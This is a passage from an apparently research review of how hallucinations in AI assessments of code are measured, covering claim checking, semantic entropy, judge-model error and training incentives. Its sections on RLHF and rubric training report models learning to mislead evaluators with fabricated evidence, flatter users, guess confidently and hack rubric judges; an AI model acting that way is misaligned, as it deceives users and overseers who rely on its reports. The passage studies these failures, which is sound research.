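This problem affects claims about code less, because the checker has all the code and can see, for example, whether a function has two loops. But a code review may also include a claim like "most teams avoid this pattern", and then the result depends on where the checker looks for evidence. Assessments of designs and proposals probably contain more claims that need outside evidence, so their measured hallucination rate could be higher just because that evidence is harder to find.

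### How vague answers escape

A model can also avoid unfounded claims by claiming very little. "The structure could be more robust and may benefit from some refactoring" contains no claim that a checker could test. The share of supported claims in such an answer is zero divided by zero, so evaluators have to decide how to score it. One training method that Amatya and colleagues tested left a model answering general questions so briefly that its replies averaged 0.1 claims each. Its share of supported claims was 10% if replies without claims counted as zero, and 78% if the analysis left them out.

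Padding an answer with obvious facts can also raise its score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to fill biographies with statements like "Biden is a human". Its FActScore rose from 54% to 83% and its SAFE precision from 62% to 85%. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82% after the same training. A model could pad a code review in the same way, by mentioning that the function takes one argument, contains two loops and returns a dictionary.

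Their remedy filters the claims before anyone checks them. The user lists facts that hold for almost anything of the kind, such as "this person exists". The filter gives each claim c a weight of

w(c) = −log P(c | the obvious facts)

where P is the estimated probability that the claim is true given those facts. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 3. The filter then keeps the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another, and drops anything that the obvious facts already imply. With it, the padded biographies' FActScore fell to 36%, below the 50% that the same model earned for ordinary ones, and GPT-2's fell below 1%.

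This deals with padding, but a vague sentence that never yields a claim still goes unpunished. SAFE's answer is to reward quantity as well. If an answer has S supported claims, precision P is the supported share and recall R is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of facts that a full answer should contain. The combined score is

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set at 20, an answer with three claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.15, so it scores only 0.26.

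That makes sense for a biography but less for a review, where one decisive objection can be worth more than twenty remarks, and where nobody knows how many points a full answer contains unless researchers planted the faults themselves. Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims in the answers they compare, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could shift scores by more than 0.1 for identical answers. For assessments, it seems better to report two numbers, the share of claims that are unfounded and the number of relevant, checkable claims per answer. Relevance has to be checked separately, because about two fifths of the long biographies in the same experiments contained true claims that didn't address the question.

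### Comparing a model with itself

Consistency methods need no source at all. A model that is making up an answer will often make up a different one next time, so researchers ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning, so that two wordings of one answer don't count as two answers. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) sets out the calculation. The researchers sample several answers, use a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probability p(c) of the answers in each group c. The semantic entropy is

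SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what the averaging function returns for an empty list. The answer is an empty dictionary five times, a division-by-zero error three times and `None` twice. With those shares as probabilities, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0.

Farquhar and colleagues use this method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and which they treat as only a subset of hallucinations. For longer texts, they split the text into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions again. Evaluators could check the factual claims in a code review the same way. Applying the method to the review as a whole wouldn't make sense, because ten reviews that each pointed out a different real fault would count as disagreeing even though all of them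 were right.

The most convincing results come from tasks where two different answers can't both be right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 models write ten programs for each of several hundred small tasks. They ran the programs on a thousand generated inputs per task and recorded how often two randomly chosen programs gave different outputs, a probability they call incoherence. Error is the probability that a program's output differs from that of a correct program. They prove that

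incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, which is twice the error. So if the measured incoherence is 12%, the error must be at least 6%, and we can establish this without knowing the right output.

On both benchmarks, ranking the models by how many tasks showed any incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many showed any error. The rank correlations were 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 is an identical order, even though measuring incoherence doesn't require a correct program. Incoherence was less reliable for judging individual tasks. It revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Where it was zero, the programs still gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on one benchmark and 5% on the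 other, compared with 30% and 11% overall.

Valentin and colleagues also found that the detection rate depends on the settings. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, it rose from 54% to 81% as they raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Someone comparing an older model with a newer one this way would have to use the same settings for both. Even then, a model whose answers vary less could look more accurate than it is.

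The guarantee covers code generation because there is a specified behaviour to get right. It doesn't cover judgements about code. Outside such tasks, consistency gives a weaker signal. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models. They report the chance that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one, so 50% is guesswork. Semantic entropy managed 57% to 67% on code and 52% to 56% on summaries. (A judge model supplied the labels of right and wrong, so its mistakes are in these figures too.)

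*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three small, older models and found that the best measure on one task was often mediocre on another. When one of the models worked from supplied documents, the best predictor of hallucination was the length of the answer. The share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. This is consistent with counting hallucinations per answer, since a longer answer has more chances to contain one. Any detector should therefore have to predict hallucination better than answer length does.

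### Why a consistent falsehood passes

Consistency methods fail when a model repeats the same mistake. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives a wrong answer and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. The entropy is then exactly zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical outputs across ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset.

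A model reviewing averaging code, for example, might make the same false claim about division by zero every time because it has learned to expect that bug in such code.

Consistency checks should be especially poor at catching the failures that the weak-checking view predicts. If training has taught a model to report unfinished work as complete, it may do so in all ten samples, and the low entropy would then reflect a strong habit. The checks should be much better at catching the random slips that the ordinary-error view predicts. A study that relied on consistency alone would therefore tend to favour the ordinary-error view, whichever view was right.

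*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes comparing answers from several models instead of one. This helps when a mistake is peculiar to one model, but less when the models learned the same misconception from similar training data. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem of correlated errors.

### Changing the frame

Claim checks don't test the verdict, but researchers can test it without deciding whether it is right. They show a model the same artefact twice and change only something that shouldn't matter, such as who is said to have written it or whether the user says they like it. If the verdict changes, it depended on something other than the artefact.

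In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. They kept each text the same but, in some versions, added a remark that the user liked, disliked or had written it. The feedback was more favourable when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it.

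In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale asked four models to evaluate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, and varied the stated author. Without a named source, the models mostly agreed with one another. When the researchers attributed the statements to a Chinese person, all four models gave them lower scores, and the effect was strongest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Such bias would be hard to see in any single evaluation, since each might look like a reasonable opinion.

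Counting changed verdicts requires a baseline, because models also change their verdicts at random. Suppose a model reviews 100 functions and 25 verdicts change when the user claims to be proud of the code. If 10 verdicts change when the user sends the same message twice, only about 15 of the 25 changes are due to the remark. Recording the direction of each change also helps. If 20 of the 25 changes are towards praise, the model is probably flattering the user, but an even split would suggest that its verdicts are unstable.

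The swapped detail also has to be irrelevant to the verdict, which can be hard to judge on open-ended tasks. A reviewer who learns that the author is a beginner might reasonably be gentler about the same fault, and the verdict ought to change if the new detail is that the code will only be run once. It is safest to change only the author's name or the user's opinion, and to ask for the verdict and its reasons in a fixed form, separately from any advice to the author.

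A stable verdict can still be worthless, since a model that called every function hard to maintain would pass every framing swap. To catch this, researchers would need to keep the frame and change the artefact, for example by copying one line of a function into five places. A model that doesn't change its verdict in response is showing roughly the indifference that the third view describes. Neither test would detect an invented fact in the supporting reasons, so those still need a claim check.

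### Judge models and what they count

Most of these methods rely on a judge model to decide whether a source supports a claim or to compare two pieces of feedback. Judge models make mistakes, and those mistakes are often biased in one direction.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues measured this in October 2026 in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They took 300 factual questions with short reference answers, had three small models answer each one, and had a person label all 900 replies. A second person independently labelled 300 of the replies, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Seven judge models then labelled the same replies.

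They mainly varied the judge's instructions. One version told the judge to look for anything the reference didn't support. Another told it to look for contradictions and false specific claims, and to accept correct additions. The two versions differ when a reply gives the right answer and adds a true detail that the short reference leaves out. The human annotators had followed the second version.

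This table gives results for the 300 replies from Mistral-7B. The human annotator found hallucinations in 153 of them and none in 147. A false alarm is a reply without hallucinations that the judge flagged, and a miss is a reply with hallucinations that it passed.

| Judge model | False alarms, "unsupported" rule | Misses, "unsupported" rule | False alarms, "false" rule | Misses, "false" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
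| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 18 | 24 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 | 43 | 2 | 117 |

Under the "unsupported" rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 replies, including 144 of the 147 sound ones. Changing the instruction removed most of those false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed, apparently because it had interpreted the first instruction more leniently. Greater capability alone therefore didn't determine what the judges counted as a hallucination. Llama-3-8B had the fewest false alarms in the table under the "false" rule, but only because it missed most of the hallucinations. Longer and more detailed instructions did not consistently improve the results.

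When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additional details from a set of replies, the false-alarm rate under the "unsupported" rule fell from 53% to 23%. Nearly everything useful in an assessment is an additional detail of this kind. A judge that counts anything missing from its reference as a hallucination would therefore produce more false alarms on open-ended answers, and a comparison between open-ended tasks and tasks with clear correctness criteria would show a large difference caused by the judge.

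### When raters could defend either label

Researchers usually validate a judge model by comparing it with human labels, but on open-ended tasks those labels are themselves open to dispute. Luke Guerdan and colleagues study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating because the criteria allow more than one reading.

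Suppose a rater must decide whether the sentence "it mixes two jobs, grouping and averaging, that belong apart" is unfounded. The rater could answer "no", because the code does both jobs, or "yes", because nothing in the code shows that they belong apart. If the form allows only one answer, a human rater may choose "no" and a judge model "yes". The comparison then records an error by the judge, even though both might have accepted either label if asked.

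Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for every label they consider reasonable, then comparing the judge's ratings with these sets. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, validating judges against forced choices, where raters must pick one label, sometimes led to choosing a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by their method.

The sets also show how much a hallucination count depends on contested items. A count can depend on them even when raters agree closely, because raters given the same narrow instruction may all apply a criterion that nobody intended.

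### Correcting for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct its count. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of unfounded claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. The flagged claims consist of real ones it caught and sound ones it flagged by mistake, so

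observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of claims, the true rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%.

Now suppose the same judge grades open-ended answers, where its specificity falls to 0.85 because sound claims are harder to confirm. If the true hallucination rate is still 13%, the judge flags about 24%. Someone relying on the raw figures would wrongly report that hallucination had risen from 20% to 24%.

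The counts that Valjakka and colleagues published contain a real case of this. GPT-5-mini judged replies from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to the same questions, using the same instruction. Under the "false" rule, its sensitivity was about 0.84 for both models, but its specificity was 0.91 on the Llama replies and only 0.78 on the Mistral ones. By the human labels, 45% of Llama's replies and 51% of Mistral's contained hallucinations, a gap of 6 points. By the judge's labels, the gap was 11 points.

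Researchers have to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of task and each model they compare. Distinguishing a specificity of 0.90 from one of 0.85 with reasonable confidence would take around 700 human-labelled sound claims of each kind.

The correction is also unreliable when the judge is poor. With a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 8% gives a corrected rate below zero, which usually means that the specificity estimate is wrong. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero. For GPT-5.4 under the "unsupported" rule, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate for the Mistral replies would move the corrected rate by about 50 percentage points.

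Disputed claims limit the correction further, because sensitivity and specificity are measured against raters' labels. Researchers can keep only the claims on which their raters agree, as Amatya and colleagues did for their headline figures, but those claims are likely to be easier and may make the judge look better than it is. Researchers can instead calculate the rate twice, counting the disputed claims first as founded and then as unfounded. If 13 claims in 100 are clearly unfounded and raters could defend either label for another 5, the rate lies between 13% and 18%, and a difference of 2 or 3 points between models could come entirely from how the raters labeled those 5.

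## What training rewards when answers are hard to check

Grading errors distort measurements, and they do more harm in training, where the model learns from them. A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, and developers then adjust it in post-training using scores for its answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and survive post-training because of how people grade answers.

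### Why prediction alone produces errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will generate false statements even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. They turn the model into a classifier by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. They then test this classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. If err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_c is the classifier's error rate, then

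err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. δ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test mixture. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. If the classifier rejects valid statements, a calibrated model still produces below-threshold statements as often as they appear in the training text. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of its below-threshold output is false.

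The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

False claims about code usually have a different cause. The code determines whether the averaging function crashes on an empty list, so the model has all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues' closest example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly. Better models can avoid errors of this kind, as the ordinary-error view predicts.

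The bound doesn't apply to a verdict that nobody can call true or false, because such a verdict counts as neither a valid answer nor an error. The bound is also weak when valid answers are nearly as numerous as errors. It covers only calibrated pretrained models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so post-training could in principle remove the problem.

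### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still hallucinate because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

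*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy because it answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% wrongly because it declined to answer most questions.

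Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

Models answer differently when the prompt states the scoring rule. When told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and guessed on questions it had previously declined to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

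Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the method raised the scores of all four models. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

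Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench, which uses conversations with real users, has language models grade answers on a general quality scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 out of 10 to an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented content. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the rubric and don't report how WildBench's graders score such answers.

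### When graders miss false claims

A model reviewing code seldom has to choose between answering and abstaining, because it can write a review and leave out the claims it is unsure of. What matters is therefore whether training rewards including each doubtful claim, which depends partly on how often the grader catches false ones.

The following illustration is invented and doesn't come from either paper. Suppose a claim earns v if the grader accepts it and costs k if the grader catches it as false. The grader accepts every true claim and catches false ones with probability c. A claim that is true with probability p then has a (1−p)·c chance of being caught, so including it pays when

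v > (1−p) · c · (v + k)

With v = 1 and k = 3, a perfect grader gives the same 75% threshold as before. The table shows how the threshold changes as the grader gets worse, and how large the penalty must be to keep it at 75%.

| Chance that the grader catches a false claim | Confidence needed when the penalty is 3 | Penalty needed for a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 |
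| 25% | None | 15 |

At a 25% catch rate, a claim that is almost certainly false is still worth including. The catch rate can also vary within a single answer. With a penalty of 3 and the catch rates from Bowkis and colleagues' example (90% for arithmetic slips, 10% for unjustified generalisations), a model would need 72% confidence to include a calculation but would include a generalisation whatever its confidence.

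Raising the penalty to make up for weak checking works only if the grader rarely flags true claims by mistake. With a penalty of 15, if the grader wrongly flagged more than about 6% of true claims, stating a claim would lower the model's expected score even when the model was certain of it. The model would learn to avoid checkable claims and write vaguely, which claim counts already fail to penalize.

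Training makes whatever scored well more likely, even if the model never does this calculation. The illustration shows why weak checking could produce more unfounded claims, but how much weaker the checking is when developers train models on assessments remains an empirical question.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when the reward comes from imperfect human judgement. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. Both tasks have answer keys, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. For the questions, one version of the reward came from a model of users' preferences on ChatbotArena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing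 the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests each.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. After training, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Training with the ChatbotArena reward raised approval of the answers to questions by 9.4 points and the judges' error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%.

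The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted also rose, from 46.7% to 70.2% on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since these were the same questions, their difficulty can't explain the rise. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence, and the trained programming model wrote less readable programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

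This is good evidence that training can make errors harder to spot without anyone intending it, and it fits Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking. But the models are small and old, the evaluators had little time, and no comparison model was trained on the full set of tests. So the experiment can't show how much of the effect better checking would have prevented.

Liang and colleagues found the same gap between approval and truth in their simulated shop. After training, more than 80% of the assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the four kinds of misleading language they tracked became 26.8% to 57.8% more frequent. They also tested the trained models on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, many of which involve recommendations or expert guidance and so are closer to open-ended advice. The increases there were much smaller, at 7.9% to 9.9%.

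Human feedback can also make models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Raters are likely to recognise many of these errors, so they probably catch a high proportion of them.

### Training on right answers

Models can still learn to hallucinate when answers are checked perfectly, if the reward gives no credit for declining to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote maths problems that were impossible to answer because information was missing or ambiguous. They found that standard reinforcement training could cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%, and that the models confidently invented answers instead.

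This result counts against a simple version of the weak-checking view, because the trouble came from training with a strong check. It fits Kalai and colleagues' argument better, since a model trained only on answerable problems gains nothing by declining to answer. The result may also apply to assessments, because "is this code well written?" also lacks necessary information if nobody has said what the code is for. But the experiment included no assessment tasks, so this is an inference.

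When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely regained the ability to decline to answer, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from giving partial credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

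Both methods are harder to use on open-ended tasks. Shi and colleagues knew which problems were unanswerable because they had made them that way. In code review, it is often a matter of judgement whether a reviewer should say that a change doesn't contain enough information to assess its speed.

### Training on rubrics

For tasks without an answer key, developers increasingly use rubrics to score responses during training. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A judge model assesses which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

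*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores tend to average out over many training examples, but a consistent bias doesn't. If a judge favours long answers, or answers that include claims of their own reliability, a model can raise its score by writing more of them without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

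In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with the same rubrics but different judges, a comparison that Wen and colleagues lacked. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The panel scored the results but played no part in the training.

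At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In this experiment, stronger checking alone prevented most of the false credit, as the weak-checking view predicts.

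Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as if it were stated, or gave credit for roughly the right topic. For example, if a criterion required a code review to name a bug and explain how to reproduce it, a judge might credit a review that only named the bug.

A stronger judge didn't help with faults the rubric didn't cover. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, a panel using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

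Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. In terms of the catch-rate illustration, most criteria rewarded an answer for including a claim, with no penalty if the claim was false.

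The trained models' answers also became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The lower rating for correctness may therefore partly reflect the larger number of claims rather than a larger share of false ones. The judges without rubrics were also language models, and the researchers trained each version only once. They describe the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline in quality as a correlation.

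Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. It randomly ignored some criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on any fixed set. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. Before training starts, *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model's attempts to exploit the rubric and repairs the weaknesses this reveals.

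### Whether better signals could be enough

None of these experiments trained a model to review code, criticise designs or judge proposals. They used small models and usually one kind of reward, whereas commercial developers can combine many. The experiments show that imperfect rewards can teach models to look better than they are, but it is only an inference that this explains how today's leading models behave on assessments.

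The opposing argument is that an imperfect judge model may still be able to improve a model, just as people can often recognise good writing that they couldn't produce. Results with the strong judge give this some support. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving until training ended. Overall quality still declined with the strong judge, but by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 on medical questions, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 on science questions.

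Today's best judges are stronger than GPT-OSS-120B, so using them could shrink the remaining decline further. But HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include, and judges without a rubric preferred the original model there too. Some of the gain on HealthBench may therefore come from the same incentive. Developers could add criteria that penalise false statements, but a judge would have to find those statements, so the result would again depend on its catch rate.

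Wei's "verifier's law" offers a more general reason for optimism: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests.

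A rubric is preparation of this kind. It makes checking an open-ended answer fast and lets a judge score many answers at once, but it doesn't make people agree, and the medical results show that its scores can move away from quality as training continues. So Wei's claim gives more reason for optimism about parts of an assessment than about the whole. If developers ran the code to test every claim a review made about crashes, training could make those claims much more reliable, but the review's overall verdict would be as hard to check as before.

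Skills learned on tasks with checkable answers could still improve a model's work on tasks without them. A model that has learned to trace code step by step for a programming test should also make fewer false claims when it reviews code. Habits, both good and bad, also seem to carry over. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, training on solvable maths problems taught models to give answers to unsolvable ones, while adding unsolvable problems made them more careful about factual questions too. All of these tasks had answer keys, so the results don't show whether skill or caution carries over to judgements that nobody can check.

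One could measure transfer by dividing a model's improvement on open-ended tasks by its improvement on checkable ones. A model that gained 20 points on checkable tasks and 5 on open-ended ones would have a ratio of 25%, if the scales were comparable and the open-ended scores were reliable. But outsiders usually can't tell what a developer trained a commercial model on. If a new model writes better design critiques, the improvement may have transferred from training on coding tests, or the developer may have trained it on design critiques with a rubric.

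## False claims in assessments of code

Outsiders may not know how developers trained a commercial model, but they can examine the assessments it writes. Assessments of code are a good place to start because researchers can often check a model's claims about a program. False claims are harder to notice in these assessments than in code the model writes, because a program that calls a nonexistent function will usually crash, while a review that describes a nonexistent fault doesn't cause an error.

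### What running the code catches

Programmers who try language models often complain that the model invented a function or a whole library, and that this destroyed their confidence in it. Simon Willison argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that these hallucinations are the least worrying because running the code produces an error straight away. The programmer can then fix the error or paste the message back to the model, and agents that run their own code often correct it without help. Prose has no such automatic check. Willison worries more about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, especially because model-written code tends to look good, with sensible names and convincing comments.

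This check has at least one gap. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a search of 576,000 code samples from 16 models for references to packages (ready-made code that programmers install) that don't exist. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they referred to, and open models invented 21.7%. The models often repeated the same invented names, so an attacker could publish malicious code under one of them. If someone installed it, the program might run without an error.

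Chris Krycho's reply to Willison, *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts that invented functions are the least dangerous errors but argues that losing confidence in the model is still right. Krycho reasons that a model that gets something wrong when it is so easy to look up will certainly get subtler things wrong too. This is compatible with Willison's position, which concerns the harm an invented function does rather than what it indicates about the rest of the output.

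When a program calls an invented function, it stops with an error whether or not anyone doubted the code. Someone reading an assessment of code gets no such automatic check or early warning. If a model calls an averaging function brittle, for example, nothing runs, so no error appears. The model might add that the function crashes on an empty list, which a programmer could test in seconds, but someone would have to doubt the claim first.

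### Inventing faults in correct code

To detect invented faults, researchers can have a model assess code that passes its tests. If the model rejects the code, at least one of its reasons is probably false.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions, written by people or by the same eight models. Each judge saw a function and a description of what it should do, and the researchers compared the verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones.

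To find out why, the researchers read 15 randomly chosen wrongful rejections from each model. In 33% of them, the model had made up the fault, which involved either statements that weren't in the function or a requirement that the code actually met. In 19%, the model had misinterpreted the code. Less common reasons included unfamiliarity with code defined elsewhere and objections about something other than correctness, such as speed. In a few cases the rejection was right and the tests had missed a bug.

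Up to about half of these rejections rested on a false claim about the code, because the model had either invented a fault or misread the code. The percentages show how wrongful rejections happen, but they are a poor guide to how often today's models invent faults, because they pool eight old models, several of which judged no better than chance.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five somewhat newer models on more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks. Each task came with a correct solution and a buggy one. Even when the models only had to say yes or no on whether the code met the requirement, they rejected 25% to 75% of the correct solutions, depending on the model and benchmark.

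Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 wrongful rejections by the main reason given. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In 14%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. In another 13%, it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. So these models mostly rejected correct code because of false claims about what it did or was supposed to do. Some of the added requirements may be defensible, though, because short task descriptions can have more than one reasonable reading.

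Benchmark exercises are short and self-contained, so they are weak evidence of how well models review real projects. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues examined 143 review comments that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder wrote about 97 code changes at the software company Atlassian. Researchers labelled 32 of the comments (22%) as hallucinated. In one of them, the model recommended a method that works only on an Optional, a Java container for a value that may be missing, even though the same piece of code showed that the value was ordinary text.

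The 22% may include some true comments. The researchers applied their strict entailment rule and also checked whether each comment kept to the purpose of the change, so a correct remark about neighbouring code could fail.

### Detecting invented comments automatically

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues built HalluJudge to find such comments without a human review to compare them with. They tried four strategies for prompting the judge model:

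- Direct assessment asks for a score from 0 (fully supported by the diff) to 4 (completely unsupported or contradicted).
- Few-shot assessment adds five worked examples, one for each score.
- Multi-step reasoning gives the judge a procedure in which it traces each claim to particular lines of the diff.
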